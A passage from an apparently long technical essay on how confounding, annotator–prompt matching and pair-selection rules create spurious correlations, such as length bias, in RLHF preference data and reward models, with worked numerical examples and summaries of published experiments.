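The figures for code blocks could also arise because, on a coding prompt, a response without a code block may contain no code at all, and voters may reject it for that reason. Voters would then value formatting the same on every prompt, but the content that accompanies it would differ.

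Suppose annotators care only about completeness. When someone asks for the capital of a country, extra words add nothing, and the longer answer wins half the time. When someone asks how to apply for a visa, the longer answer is more complete in 80% of pairs, so it wins 80% of the time. Length itself does not affect the label for either kind of question, but in an equal mixture of the two, the longer answer wins 65% of the time. A reward model that detects length more easily than completeness may learn to score longer answers higher, even for questions about capitals.

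Adjusting for the prompt doesn't separate the effect of length from that of completeness, because longer answers to the visa question still tend to be more complete. It helps to include pairs in which the longer answer is less complete. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran an UltraFeedback experiment in which a weighted sum of truthfulness and instruction-following determined each label. They measured how much worse a reward model performs when there are few pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better.

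They labelled ties at random and drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs. In each set, they controlled the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. The reward models were trained only on the texts and labels, not the scores. Each model was a small neural network that took its input from a fixed language model, Llama-3-8B. They trained three models per training set from different random starts.

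One test set had the same correlation as the training data. The other contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which produced a correlation of −0.8. Only such pairs show how annotators weigh the two attributes against each other, because any positive weights give the same winner when one response is better on both. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of these conflicting pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. The second column of the table applies this formula, and the other columns give the measured accuracies.

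| Training correlation | Conflicting pairs in training (approximate) | Accuracy at the training correlation | Accuracy on conflicting pairs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

A developer who tested the model only on data like the training data would barely notice the problem, because accuracy there falls by less than two points from the top of the table to the bottom. The gap at zero correlation probably exists because pairs whose attributes favor different responses tend to have closer rewards, which makes them harder for any model.

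Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem, because enough data would reveal the correct weights as long as some conflicting pairs exist. Their experiment varied which pairs were selected, not the kinds of prompt, and used a formula instead of people to label them. Still, a developer who collected mostly prompts like the visa question would face the same shortage of informative pairs.

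### Prompts that ask for a particular length

Sometimes the prompt specifies a length. If a user asks for 150 words or fewer, a 400-word answer doesn't follow the instruction, even if it is otherwise good. Length is then part of the content, Q, and a reward model should take it into account. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that such requests may create a legitimate correlation between length and preference.

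Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, first tested how much ordinary reward models use the prompt. They trained six models on human rankings from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, and then replaced each test prompt with either the words "empty prompt" or an unrelated prompt. The models still chose the same response in 85% to 92% of cases, so they had learned little about how the prompt changes the value of a response. A model that scored response y to prompt x as f(x) + g(y) would choose the same response every time, because f(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

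Instead, the models had largely learned to choose the longer response. One model's accuracy was 96% when the response people preferred was at least 100 words longer than the other, and 9% when it was at least 100 words shorter. Yet the models could not apply a word limit. When two responses had the same meaning but only one met the limit in the prompt, they chose correctly about half the time.

Adding word limits to ordinary training pairs, and rewarding whichever response obeys, teaches models to follow the limits. But Cai and colleagues found that this often left their judgment of quality no better, and sometimes worse. Their alternative keeps the response fixed and compares two prompts:

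1. Take a response that annotators preferred, and add a word limit that it breaks. The model should score the response higher with the original prompt than with the new one.
2. Take a response that annotators rejected, and add a word limit that it meets. The model should score this response higher with the new prompt than with the original.

The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same except that the prompts now compete. For a response y, the probability that prompt x suits it better than prompt x′ is

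P(x beats x′ | y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x′, y)).

Cai and colleagues trained a model on both these comparisons and the original human labels. With either kind of data alone, accuracy on word limits fell below 50%. When trained only on the comparisons, the model learned to lower the score whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the response met it.

With both, it rose to between 85% and 93%. To test quality separately, they had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, making the better response shorter in one version and longer in the other. Accuracy on these pairs was 54% to 61% for ordinary reward models and 70% to 73% for the new ones. In a small check, 20 volunteers agreed with 90.5% of the labels on the rewritten pairs they saw.

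This is good evidence that a model can learn to obey word limits without favouring length in general. But the extra comparisons are not human preferences, because no annotator said that a rejected answer becomes better when someone adds a limit that it happens to meet. Ordinary labels could not settle this either, since they leave each prompt's baseline score undetermined, and the new comparisons set part of that baseline by assumption. The method also handles only explicit limits. A request for a summary implies a length without stating one, so the algorithm has no word limit to check.

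### Backdoor adjustment in Causal DPO

Even if the prompt confounds style with the label, a reward model does not need to adjust separately for topic and difficulty, because it takes the whole prompt as input. Fixing the prompt and both responses also fixes their topic and difficulty, so neither can confound the comparison. The remaining confounders lie outside the texts, such as the instructions people received or, where annotators write their own prompts, their expertise.

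Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to adjust for confounders of this kind. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their confounder, U, is different in each of two datasets:

- In HH-RLHF, U is the task. Some people wrote ordinary requests and chose the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the safer response. The arrows are U → X and U → L.
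- In SHP, which consists of Reddit posts and comments, U is one of 18 communities. Each community affects the questions, the answers and the votes, which adds U → Y.

The adjustment has the same form as the one for models:

P(L | do(x, y1, y2)) = Σ P(L | x, y1, y2, U = u) × P(U = u), summed over u.

Adjusting for U is valid only if U includes enough information to block every backdoor path between the texts and the label. Le and colleagues assume that they observe all the confounders, and concede that the adjustment may be incomplete if they do not. In HH-RLHF, the assumption fails if, among people doing the same task, an unrecorded trait affects both the prompts they write and the responses they choose. Expertise could easily be such a trait. U must also exclude anything that the prompt or responses cause, because conditioning on it can open a collider path.

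Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock, and one response explains while the other declines. People doing the helpfulness task choose the explanation 80% of the time, and people doing the harmlessness task choose it 10% of the time. If 95% of such prompts come from the harmlessness task, the explanation wins 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 10 = 13.5% of the recorded comparisons. Le and colleagues give both tasks equal weight, so the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45%. This is how often the explanation would win if people doing each task judged the prompt equally often. It isn't necessarily a better guide to how a chatbot should respond, since a developer may want safety to count for more when a request is risky.

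The algorithm does not calculate the 45%, because it ignores the task under which the annotator gave each label. For each training pair, it draws several values of U at random, inserts each into the prompt, and applies the usual DPO loss with the one recorded label. A refusal that won in the harmlessness task therefore also counts as a win when the inserted value is "helpfulness". In the lock example, the explanation wins 13.5% of the comparisons under either inserted value, so a model that fits them perfectly will predict 13.5% for both, and averaging the two gives the unadjusted rate of 13.5%. To obtain 45%, the algorithm would have to keep each label with its own task, and the data would need to include enough similar prompts judged under each task.

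The method improved accuracy in predicting which response people preferred. For three small language models, accuracy rose from 59–61% with ordinary DPO to about 64% on SHP, and from 57–60% to 58–63% on HH-RLHF. When another language model compared the models' outputs with the responses people preferred, the new method had the highest win rate in five of six cases. The exception was the largest model on HH-RLHF, where the method did worse than ordinary DPO.

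These gains may come from the varied prompts acting as extra training data. They are not evidence that the method removed confounding, because the test examples came from the same datasets and had the same link between U and the prompt. The unadjusted rate is therefore the right one for predicting their labels. Testing the adjustment would require breaking that link, for example by asking people doing the helpfulness task to judge responses to prompts from the harmlessness task.

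## Who writes the prompt and who rates the responses

In HH-RLHF, the people who judged the responses also wrote the prompts, so tasks and prompts are correlated. Many datasets share this arrangement. It adds the arrow H → X to the causal graph, because what annotators know and want (H) affects the prompts they write (X). The same traits affect which responses they choose (L) through H → L. How much this distorts a reward model depends on how a project pairs prompts with annotators.

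### Three ways to match prompts with annotators

When annotators rate responses to their own prompts, their traits (H) can affect both the prompt (X) and the preference label (L), so the path X ← H → L is open. An association between one kind of prompt and a preference for one kind of response may then be due entirely to the annotators' traits. Comparing annotators who share the relevant traits closes the path, but only if the project recorded every trait that affects both the prompt and the label.

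Randomly assigning prompts to annotators removes the arrow H → X, because annotators' traits no longer affect which prompts they see. Doctors and builders, for example, get the same mixture of prompts. Annotators still differ in which responses they choose, but the analyst doesn't need to record anything to close the path through H.

Many projects instead route prompts to people with the right skill or language, or to whoever is available. Let R be the event that a given prompt goes to a given annotator. The prompt X and the annotator H both affect R, so the graph contains X → R ← H → L. The dataset includes only the pairings that happened, which conditions on the collider R, links prompts with annotators, and opens the path from X to L. Adjusting for the variables used for routing closes this path. That is easier than adjusting for the causes of self-written prompts, because the project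 chose the routing rule and can log it. However, a strict rule still eliminates overlap. If only Hindi speakers rate Hindi prompts, we cannot use adjustment to learn what French speakers would have chosen.

Routing prompts to whichever annotators are available can introduce confounding. Suppose night-shift annotators differ from day-shift ones, and prompts arriving at night come from another continent. Time of day is then a common cause of the prompt and the annotator, and the analyst has to adjust for it or for the annotator's identity.

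### The medical experts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use medical experts to illustrate the problem with having raters write their own prompts. Experts tend to ask about niche topics, which lead to long responses full of jargon, and they also like such responses more than untrained users do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 doctors and 400 other people each write one prompt and choose between a technical and a plain answer. Doctors choose the technical answer 80% of the time and the others 30% of the time, whatever the question. Doctors write 90 niche questions and 10 general ones, while the others write 10 niche questions and 390 general ones. The technical answer then wins this often:

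| Design | Niche questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| People rate answers to their own prompts | 75% | 31% |
| Random assignment | 40% | 40% |
| Only doctors rate niche questions, only others rate general ones | 80% | 30% |

The kind of question has no effect on anyone's choice, but only random assignment shows this without further analysis. When raters write their own prompts, an analyst who knows which raters are doctors can compare the doctors' choices on niche and general questions and find 80% for both. With strict routing, this comparison is impossible because no doctor rated a general question.

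If each annotator rates many prompts, recording their identity helps even without data on their traits, because a person's fixed traits are the same across all their ratings. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to response times. It treats fast choices as a sign of strong preferences, but compares times only within groups such as one annotator's judgments, since some people are faster than others.

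The 75% may not be a mistake. It is the correct average for the people who write a given prompt, provided that their traits don't affect the responses in some other way. If the same kinds of people keep writing the same kinds of prompts, a reward model trained on self-written prompts will suit most of them. It may even do better than one trained on randomly assigned prompts, because a self-written prompt gives some information about who wrote it.

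In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that such clues are useful. They invited 530 people who had rated responses two years earlier to compare several models without knowing which was which. A model adapted to each person's earlier ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everybody's ratings. The researchers point out that prompts loosely sort users by preference, so pooled training can learn which preferences go with which prompts. This would help explain the small difference, though the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

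The reward model can favor the wrong answer when someone other than a doctor asks the doctor's question. A patient who has just learned the name of a rare disease may type exactly what a specialist would. In the example, seven in ten such people want the plain answer, but the reward model has learned to score technical answers higher on niche questions.

### When the annotator's aim determines the prompt

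Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF to test what happens when annotators with one aim rate responses to prompts that usually come from annotators with another. The original dataset has no such cases, because people with different aims wrote the ordinary requests and the provocative ones. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already created the missing labels by having GPT-3.5 judge comparisons by the opposite aim.

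From this extended dataset, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each. In each set, half the comparisons had helpfulness as the aim and half had harmlessness. The share of comparisons whose prompt came from the part of the dataset matching the aim rose from 50% to 100% across the sets, in steps of ten points. The aim and the type of prompt are unrelated at 50% and always match at 100%, as they do in the original HH-RLHF.

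They trained three reward models on each set. All three models received the aim along with the texts, but not the type of prompt.

- The base model treats the aim as one more input.
- The multihead model first converts the prompt and response into a shared representation, then scores it with one of two separate heads, depending on the aim.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from the shared representation, while the rest of the model learns to make that guess fail. Since aim and prompt type go together in training, this pushes the representation to discard the prompt type.

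The table gives accuracy on new comparisons. In the mismatched ones, the aim and the type of prompt disagree.

| Matching prompts in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | All three, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9–66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5–67.6% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2–68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1–68.4% |

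In the last row, all three models score below 55% on mismatched prompts, where guessing would score 50%. In their training data, nobody judged an ordinary request for harmlessness or a provocative one for helpfulness. If refusals usually won in the harmlessness half, either people judging for harmlessness prefer refusals, or refusals are the better response to provocative prompts whatever the aim. Both explanations predict the same training labels and differ only on cases missing from the training data, so a million more matched comparisons wouldn't distinguish them. Correlated response attributes, by contrast, mostly slow learning, as long as some pairs separate them.

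The better architectures help only when the training data contains some overlap. Going from no mismatched comparisons to 3,000 raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched prompts by 5.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the multihead model and 1.0 for the base model. With no mismatched comparisons, the adversarial model did worst. A developer who tested only on matched prompts would have missed the problem, because accuracy on those prompts was about as high in the last row of the table as in any other.

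The size of the effect is uncertain because the mismatched labels came from GPT-3.5, which agreed with the original human label in only 63% of cases even when it judged by the same aim. The models in the last row learned only from human labels and then had to predict GPT-3.5's choices, while about half the training labels in the first row already came from GPT-3.5. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the unfamiliar labeller rather than the missing overlap.

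There is also an argument for keeping the original link. Siththaranjan and colleagues noticed that models trained on the original labels detected the type of prompt, and scored responses to provocative prompts on harmlessness and responses to ordinary prompts on helpfulness. This is roughly what most developers want. The approach becomes risky when a prompt looks like one type but belongs to the other, as with a request for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

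### Annotators who merely differ

Confounding requires that annotators' traits affect both the prompt and the label. If the traits affect only the label, annotators differ but there is no confounding. In the medical example, random assignment gives 40%, the correct average for the 500 people, although the figure is 80% for doctors and 30% for everyone else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this difference between groups heterogeneity, and warn that a language model tuned to the average may serve some groups badly.

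Some factors that affect the choice, such as the annotator's income or aim, are not inputs to a reward model trained on such a mixture. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these factors "hidden context". They prove that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here, a response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the whole pool.

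The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score. The loss is then lowest when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a beats c), summed over all responses c,

where a response counts as beating itself half the time. The left side increases with r(a), so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the order stays the same when training also penalises large scores.

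An example of how this can go wrong applies the numbers from one of their proofs to three answers to a medical question. The 100 annotators fall into groups of 60, 30 and 10, and each always chooses the answer they value more.

| Answer | Value to the 60 | Value to the 30 | Value to the 10 | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 57% |
| Plain | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 60% |
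| Brief | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 33% |

The technical answer beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, and the plain answer beats the brief one by 90 to 10. The technical answer's Borda count is (50 + 60 + 60)/3 = 57%, and the plain answer's is (40 + 50 + 90)/3 = 60%. The reward model therefore ranks the plain answer first, although the technical one has the highest average value and beats both of the others. In voting theory, an option that beats every other head to head is a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the fact that the Borda count doesn't always rank such an option first among the known flaws that RLHF inherits. Under the best-fitting scores, the technical answer would beat the plain one only 46% of the time, but it actually does so 60% of the time.

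The result also depends on which other responses are in the pool. Without the brief answer, the technical one wins by 60 to 40 and the reward model ranks it first, even though no annotator has changed their opinion of the two remaining answers.

Whether the Borda count is a bad rule is debatable. The technical answer is worthless to 40 people, so a developer might reasonably prefer the plain one as a compromise. But the rule can harm a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, and the students who depend on it lose far more than the others gain.

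Votes alone can't show how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Suppose half of the annotators prefer response b to response a by 3 points, and the other half prefer a by 1 point. Response b is then better by 1 point on average. If the margins are swapped, b is worse by 1 point on average. The votes split equally in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons could not distinguish them. This matters less when disagreement is similar for all responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's deviations from the average value are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then, under a mild further condition, the Borda count and the average value produce the same ranking.

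Their experiment shows that hidden context can do harm without any confounding. They relabelled a random half of HH-RLHF by the opposite aim (harmlessness instead of helpfulness, or the reverse), so that the prompt no longer revealed the aim. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on the mixture. Training a model on the mixture to predict a range of scores for each response, and ranking responses by the low end, reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%. This model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, two points below the standard model trained on the mixture. The method doesn't require information about anyone's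 aim, but using it assumes that caution is the right response to disagreement.

### Who asks what in public datasets

PRISM is unusually well suited to studying these problems. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and scored the responses. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a profile with the person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, country and experience with language models. Participants also wrote a short description of their values. They were asked to hold two conversations on any subject, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial.

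When people could choose any topic, their identity predicted what they asked about. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. After adjusting for conversation type, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance alone.

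The arrow H → X is therefore present in PRISM, but different people's prompts still overlap a lot. When Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts with nearly the same meaning, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People still preferred different responses when they asked the same thing, so differences in topic can't explain all the disagreement. The overlap is reassuring about demographic confounding, but less so about confounding by expertise or aims, because two people of the same age, gender and religion can ask about a drug for very different reasons.

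Participants' choice of topic can also distort the rankings of models. In Kirk and colleagues' deliberately silly example, men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 has little information about them, so men appear to dislike GPT-4. They partly address this by ranking models on a subset in which everyone had an equal number of conversations of each type. In that subset, one model still fell seven places when the ranking used only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places when it used only those in Africa. People in different regions could still choose different subjects within each type of conversation, so these shifts may reflect differences in topic as well as taste.

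Analysts can't make such adjustments on compar:IA. Visitors write whatever they like, and fewer than 6% of queries use a suggested prompt. To keep participation easy and protect privacy, the site requires no account and collects no identifiers beyond short-term session IDs. Termignon and colleagues report that science, technology and education make up 32% of prompt topics, possibly because schools and universities use the site heavily. They expect more than 1.5 million students to use it through a national digital skills programme in 2026. If students ask for more explanations and also favour simpler ones, both the prompts and the votes will shift, and analysts won't be able to tell which records came from students. They can still use the votes to see which responses win among the people who ask a given question, but not how another group would vote on it.

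*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a survey that comes close to the random design. About 15,000 people in five countries each saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60, and chose among four responses in a local language. Because the prompts were translated, a person's language didn't determine which prompts they saw, and differences between countries can't come from what people chose to ask. They could still come partly from the translations. Preferences also varied widely within every country. The paper's public dataset, Community Alignment, includes more than 2,500 prompts that at least ten people rated, so an analyst can compare annotators on the same texts.

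These designs may help explain why the gap in flattery between chosen and rejected responses differs across datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses agreed with claims in users' prompts. They took the share of comparisons in which the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. For false or unfounded claims about morality and relationships, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

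Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts. Someone who believes that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault may say so in the prompt and then vote for the response that agrees. The belief affects both the prompt and the label, which is the path X ← H → L. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also wrote their prompts, but they were playing the part of a user and may have had less at stake. This would explain why they rewarded agreement with such claims less than Chatbot Arena's voters did, though the datasets also differ in their responses, instructions and participants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to a combination of who judges, what examples they see and what instructions they are given. They suggest, for example, that Community Alignment's annotators may have thought more explicitly about values.

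### What random assignment costs

Someone with no stake in the quarrel may judge the responses more fairly, but a randomly chosen annotator may not understand an answer about a drug interaction or a failing piece of code. Suppose that the 400 people without medical training choose at random when they face a niche question. The technical answer then wins 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56% of the time, and 40 of those 56 percentage points come from guessing. Real annotators probably don't guess evenly, because people who can't check what a response says have more reason to rely on its length or layout. A design that closes the path through H may therefore strengthen the effect of style on the label.

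Annotators can also understand an answer without knowing whether it suits the person who asked. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) tested how well people infer someone else's preferences from a description of that person. Three annotators judged each of 300 cases. Pairs of annotators agreed about 60% of the time, and annotators often failed to identify what the person had preferred. Random assignment therefore changes what the label measures, because annotators report either what they would want if they had asked the question or what they imagine the asker wants. The instructions should specify which of these to report.

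Letting annotators skip prompts they don't understand undoes part of the randomisation. Whether someone skips depends on both the prompt and the person, so experts again rate most of the niche prompts. Removing annotators whose answers look inconsistent can have a similar effect. A safer compromise is to randomise among people who are competent to judge. For example, assigning medical prompts at random to doctors prevents confounding among the doctors, but it doesn't show what patients want.

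When there are few annotators, it also helps to deliberately balance which conditions each one sees. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, six annotators judged coding answers on behalf of two imaginary users. Every annotator saw both users, both pairs of models, and both the original and the personalised prompts, so no annotator's taste could affect only one of these conditions.

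A project could also have the person who wrote a prompt and several randomly chosen people judge the same two responses. If the writers' choices differ systematically from the others', either the writers want something different or they understand the question better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting short explanations along with choices, which could help distinguish these two causes. For example, an explanation might show that the writer noticed a wrong dose in the rejected response, or that they disliked being contradicted, a preference that a developer may not want to reproduce.

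## How choosing response pairs creates correlations

Comparisons go missing because annotators skip prompts, developers choose which responses to pair, and filters then delete some of the judgments. A reward model trains only on the remaining records, which have S = 1 in the causal graph. As a result, style and the preference label can be correlated in the training data even if no annotator cares about style.

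The table shows which arrows each selection rule adds. J, a score or verdict from an AI judge or an existing reward model, usually depends on both content and style (Q → J ← A).

| Selection rule | Arrows into S |
|---|---|
| Pair responses from particular models | M → S |
| Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest | J → S |
| Drop responses for their length or quality | A → S, Q → S |
| Drop ties | L → S |
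| Keep pairs on which annotators agree | L → S |
| Keep pairs on which annotators and an AI judge agree | L → S, J → S |
| Require a minimum margin between two scores | J → S, or L → S if annotators gave the scores |
| Remove inconsistent annotators | L → S, because the check uses their labels |
| Record only the users who vote | H → S, X → S, Y → S, and often L → S |

### A filter that links goodness with length

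Suppose goodness and length are independent. Of 100 responses, 25 are good and long, 25 good and short, 25 bad and long, and 25 bad and short. A developer keeps only responses that are good or long, which removes the 25 that are bad and short. Half of the remaining long responses are good, but all of the remaining short ones are. The correlation between goodness and length has fallen from zero to −0.5.

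S is a collider (Q → S ← A). If annotators who care only about goodness compare a long response with a short one from the kept set, the long response loses when it is bad and wins half the time when it is good, so it wins 25% of these comparisons. A reward model that detects length more easily than goodness may learn to penalise length.

Veitch and colleagues give an example of selection using film reviews. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, it might contain most romantic comedies but only the excellent horror films. The cut-off would then create a correlation between genre and rating. The researchers also prove that selection can imply a different invariance condition from confounding.

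### Three kinds of selection

A filter can change the mix of records without changing how length relates to winning. To see when it does, let L = 1 if a response beats a fixed reference answer, and let k(L, a) be the probability of keeping a record with that label and length a. Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of winning among kept records = original log-odds + log(k(1, a) / k(0, a)).

Suppose long responses win 60 of 100 comparisons and short ones win 50 of 100. The odds of winning are 1.5 for long responses and 1 for short ones, so the odds ratio is 1.5. Three filters have these effects:

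| Records deleted | Long: wins–losses | Short: wins–losses | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60–40 (60%) | 50–50 (50%) | 1.5 |
| Half of the long responses | 30–20 (60%) | 50–50 (50%) | 1.5 |
| Half of all wins | 30–40 (43%) | 25–50 (33%) | 1.5 |
| Half of the long responses' losses | 60–20 (75%) | 50–50 (50%) | 3.0 |

Deleting half of the long responses, whatever their result, leaves both win rates unchanged because k(1, a) = k(0, a). The same is true of any filter that uses only causes of the label that the reward model fully observes. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, applies such a filter to its chat and multi-turn pairs by limiting the difference in length to 100 tokens. This kind of filter can still remove overlap, and a reward model trained without large differences in length has to extrapolate when it scores a pair that has one.

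The good-or-long filter is also harmless if the reward model can observe goodness, because the filter doesn't change how annotators choose between any two given responses. It does harm when the model can observe only length and has to use it as a proxy for goodness.

Deleting half of all wins lowers both win rates but doesn't change the odds ratio, because selection on the label alone shifts every log-odds by the same amount. A logistic model needs a constant to absorb that shift, and in this example the reference answer's score can serve as one. If the label records whether the first response won, the shift looks like an effect of position.

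Dropping ties similarly leaves the ratio of wins to losses unchanged for every pair, but it changes the percentages. *BA-DPO* (2026) drops the 26% of judgments that annotators marked as ties in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four judgments each. Where one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one wins 73% of the remaining judgments. If ties were as common among those pairs as in the whole dataset and counted as half a win, the figure would be 0.74 × 73 + 0.26 × 50 = 67%.

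Deleting half of the long responses' losses doubles the odds ratio, because retention depends on label and length together. Retention also depends on both together in the length balancing described earlier, which deletes long winners and short losers. Filtering leaves the odds ratio unchanged only if label and length affect retention separately, so that k is the product of one term for each.

These three results are algebra. Applying them to a real dataset requires knowing k, which an analyst can't recover from the kept records alone.

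### When the generating model decides the label

Some developers avoid human annotation by pairing a large model's response with a small model's and labelling the large model's response as the winner. The model that wrote each response (M) then directly determines the label (L), so any stylistic difference (A) between the two models predicts the label through the path A ← M → L.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single style feature predicts such labels. If the large model uses the feature with probability p and the small one with probability q, a guess based on the feature alone is correct with probability

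½ + ½ |p − q|.

If the large model uses bold type in 80% of its responses and the small one in 30%, bold type predicts the label 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. An overall average can hide this correlation. If the large model uses bold type 50 percentage points more often in maths and 50 points less often in writing, the gap may average out to zero, but bold type still predicts the label 75% of the time within each subject.

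Curci and colleagues generated responses to one set of prompts with several pairs of models. They compared these responses with the original dataset, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models.

| Source of the pairs | Winner is the longer response |
|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% |
| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | 47.7% |
| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | 43.8% |
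| Many models, ranked by an AI judge | 55.3% |

The size and even the direction of the length bias therefore depend on which models the developer chooses. Pairs without much length bias can still differ in other ways. For two of the single-pair datasets, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on formatting features, excluding length, of answers to school maths problems. It ranked a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one dataset and 100% of the time for the other.

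Training on single-pair data also gave worse results. On four benchmarks, the original data raised the average score of a small OLMo2 model by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. Data drawn from nine models, still without a judge, beat the average single-pair dataset by 0.4 to 1.2 points for three of the four models tested. This is consistent with a larger pool weakening the shortcuts. But the nine-model dataset also ranked models by benchmark results instead of size, and Curci and colleagues didn't alter the style features directly because they considered it impractical for such varied data. They also point out that a larger pool won't remove the bias if better models generally write longer answers.

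### Picking by score

A developer can instead draw several responses from one model, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this as conventional practice, often with five responses per prompt. Developers usually use the scores to label the pairs too, although they could ask people to judge them.

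Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt exaggerates differences in any feature that correlates with score. Suppose that, among responses to one prompt, score and length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3. In a random pair, the higher-scoring response is the longer one 60% of the time. Under the same scoring rule, the highest-scoring of five responses is longer than the lowest-scoring about 69% of the time, and with 200 responses this rises to about 89%.

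In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model picked from five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average, and the model picked the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That seems right, but random picking would select the longest candidate for only 20% of prompts, so the picking did favour longer responses.

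Xiao and colleagues increased the number of responses from 5 to 200 and found that pairing the best with the worst did not steadily improve the trained models and often made them worse. Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean score worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring one. The researchers suspect overfitting. Exaggerated style preferences could also contribute, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

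A minimum margin between scores can have an even stronger effect. Suppose the scorer gives a response one point for being good and one for being long, and the developer requires a lead of two points. Every remaining pair then has a good long response and a bad short one. Because goodness and length never conflict in these pairs, even accurate labels can't show how annotators weigh one against the other. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) warns that length bias in scoring models would corrupt the selection, and counters it with length-balanced sampling and a length penalty when training those models.

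Some margin between the two responses' scores is useful because labels for nearly equal responses are mostly noise. *AIR* (2025) found that score margins of two or three points gave average performance 1.29 points higher than smaller margins and 5.42 points higher than larger ones. Xiao and colleagues also got poor results from pairs with very close scores. But the choice of the rejected response may matter less than these results suggest. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites earlier work in which pairing the best response with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst.

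### Keeping the labels on which judges agree

Suppose humans choose the longer response 50% of the time, and an AI judge independently chooses it 70% of the time. Both choose the longer response in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of pairs, and both choose the shorter one in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree, the longer response wins in 35/50 = 70% of them. The remaining labels are all real human choices, but they favor longer responses as often as the AI judge does.

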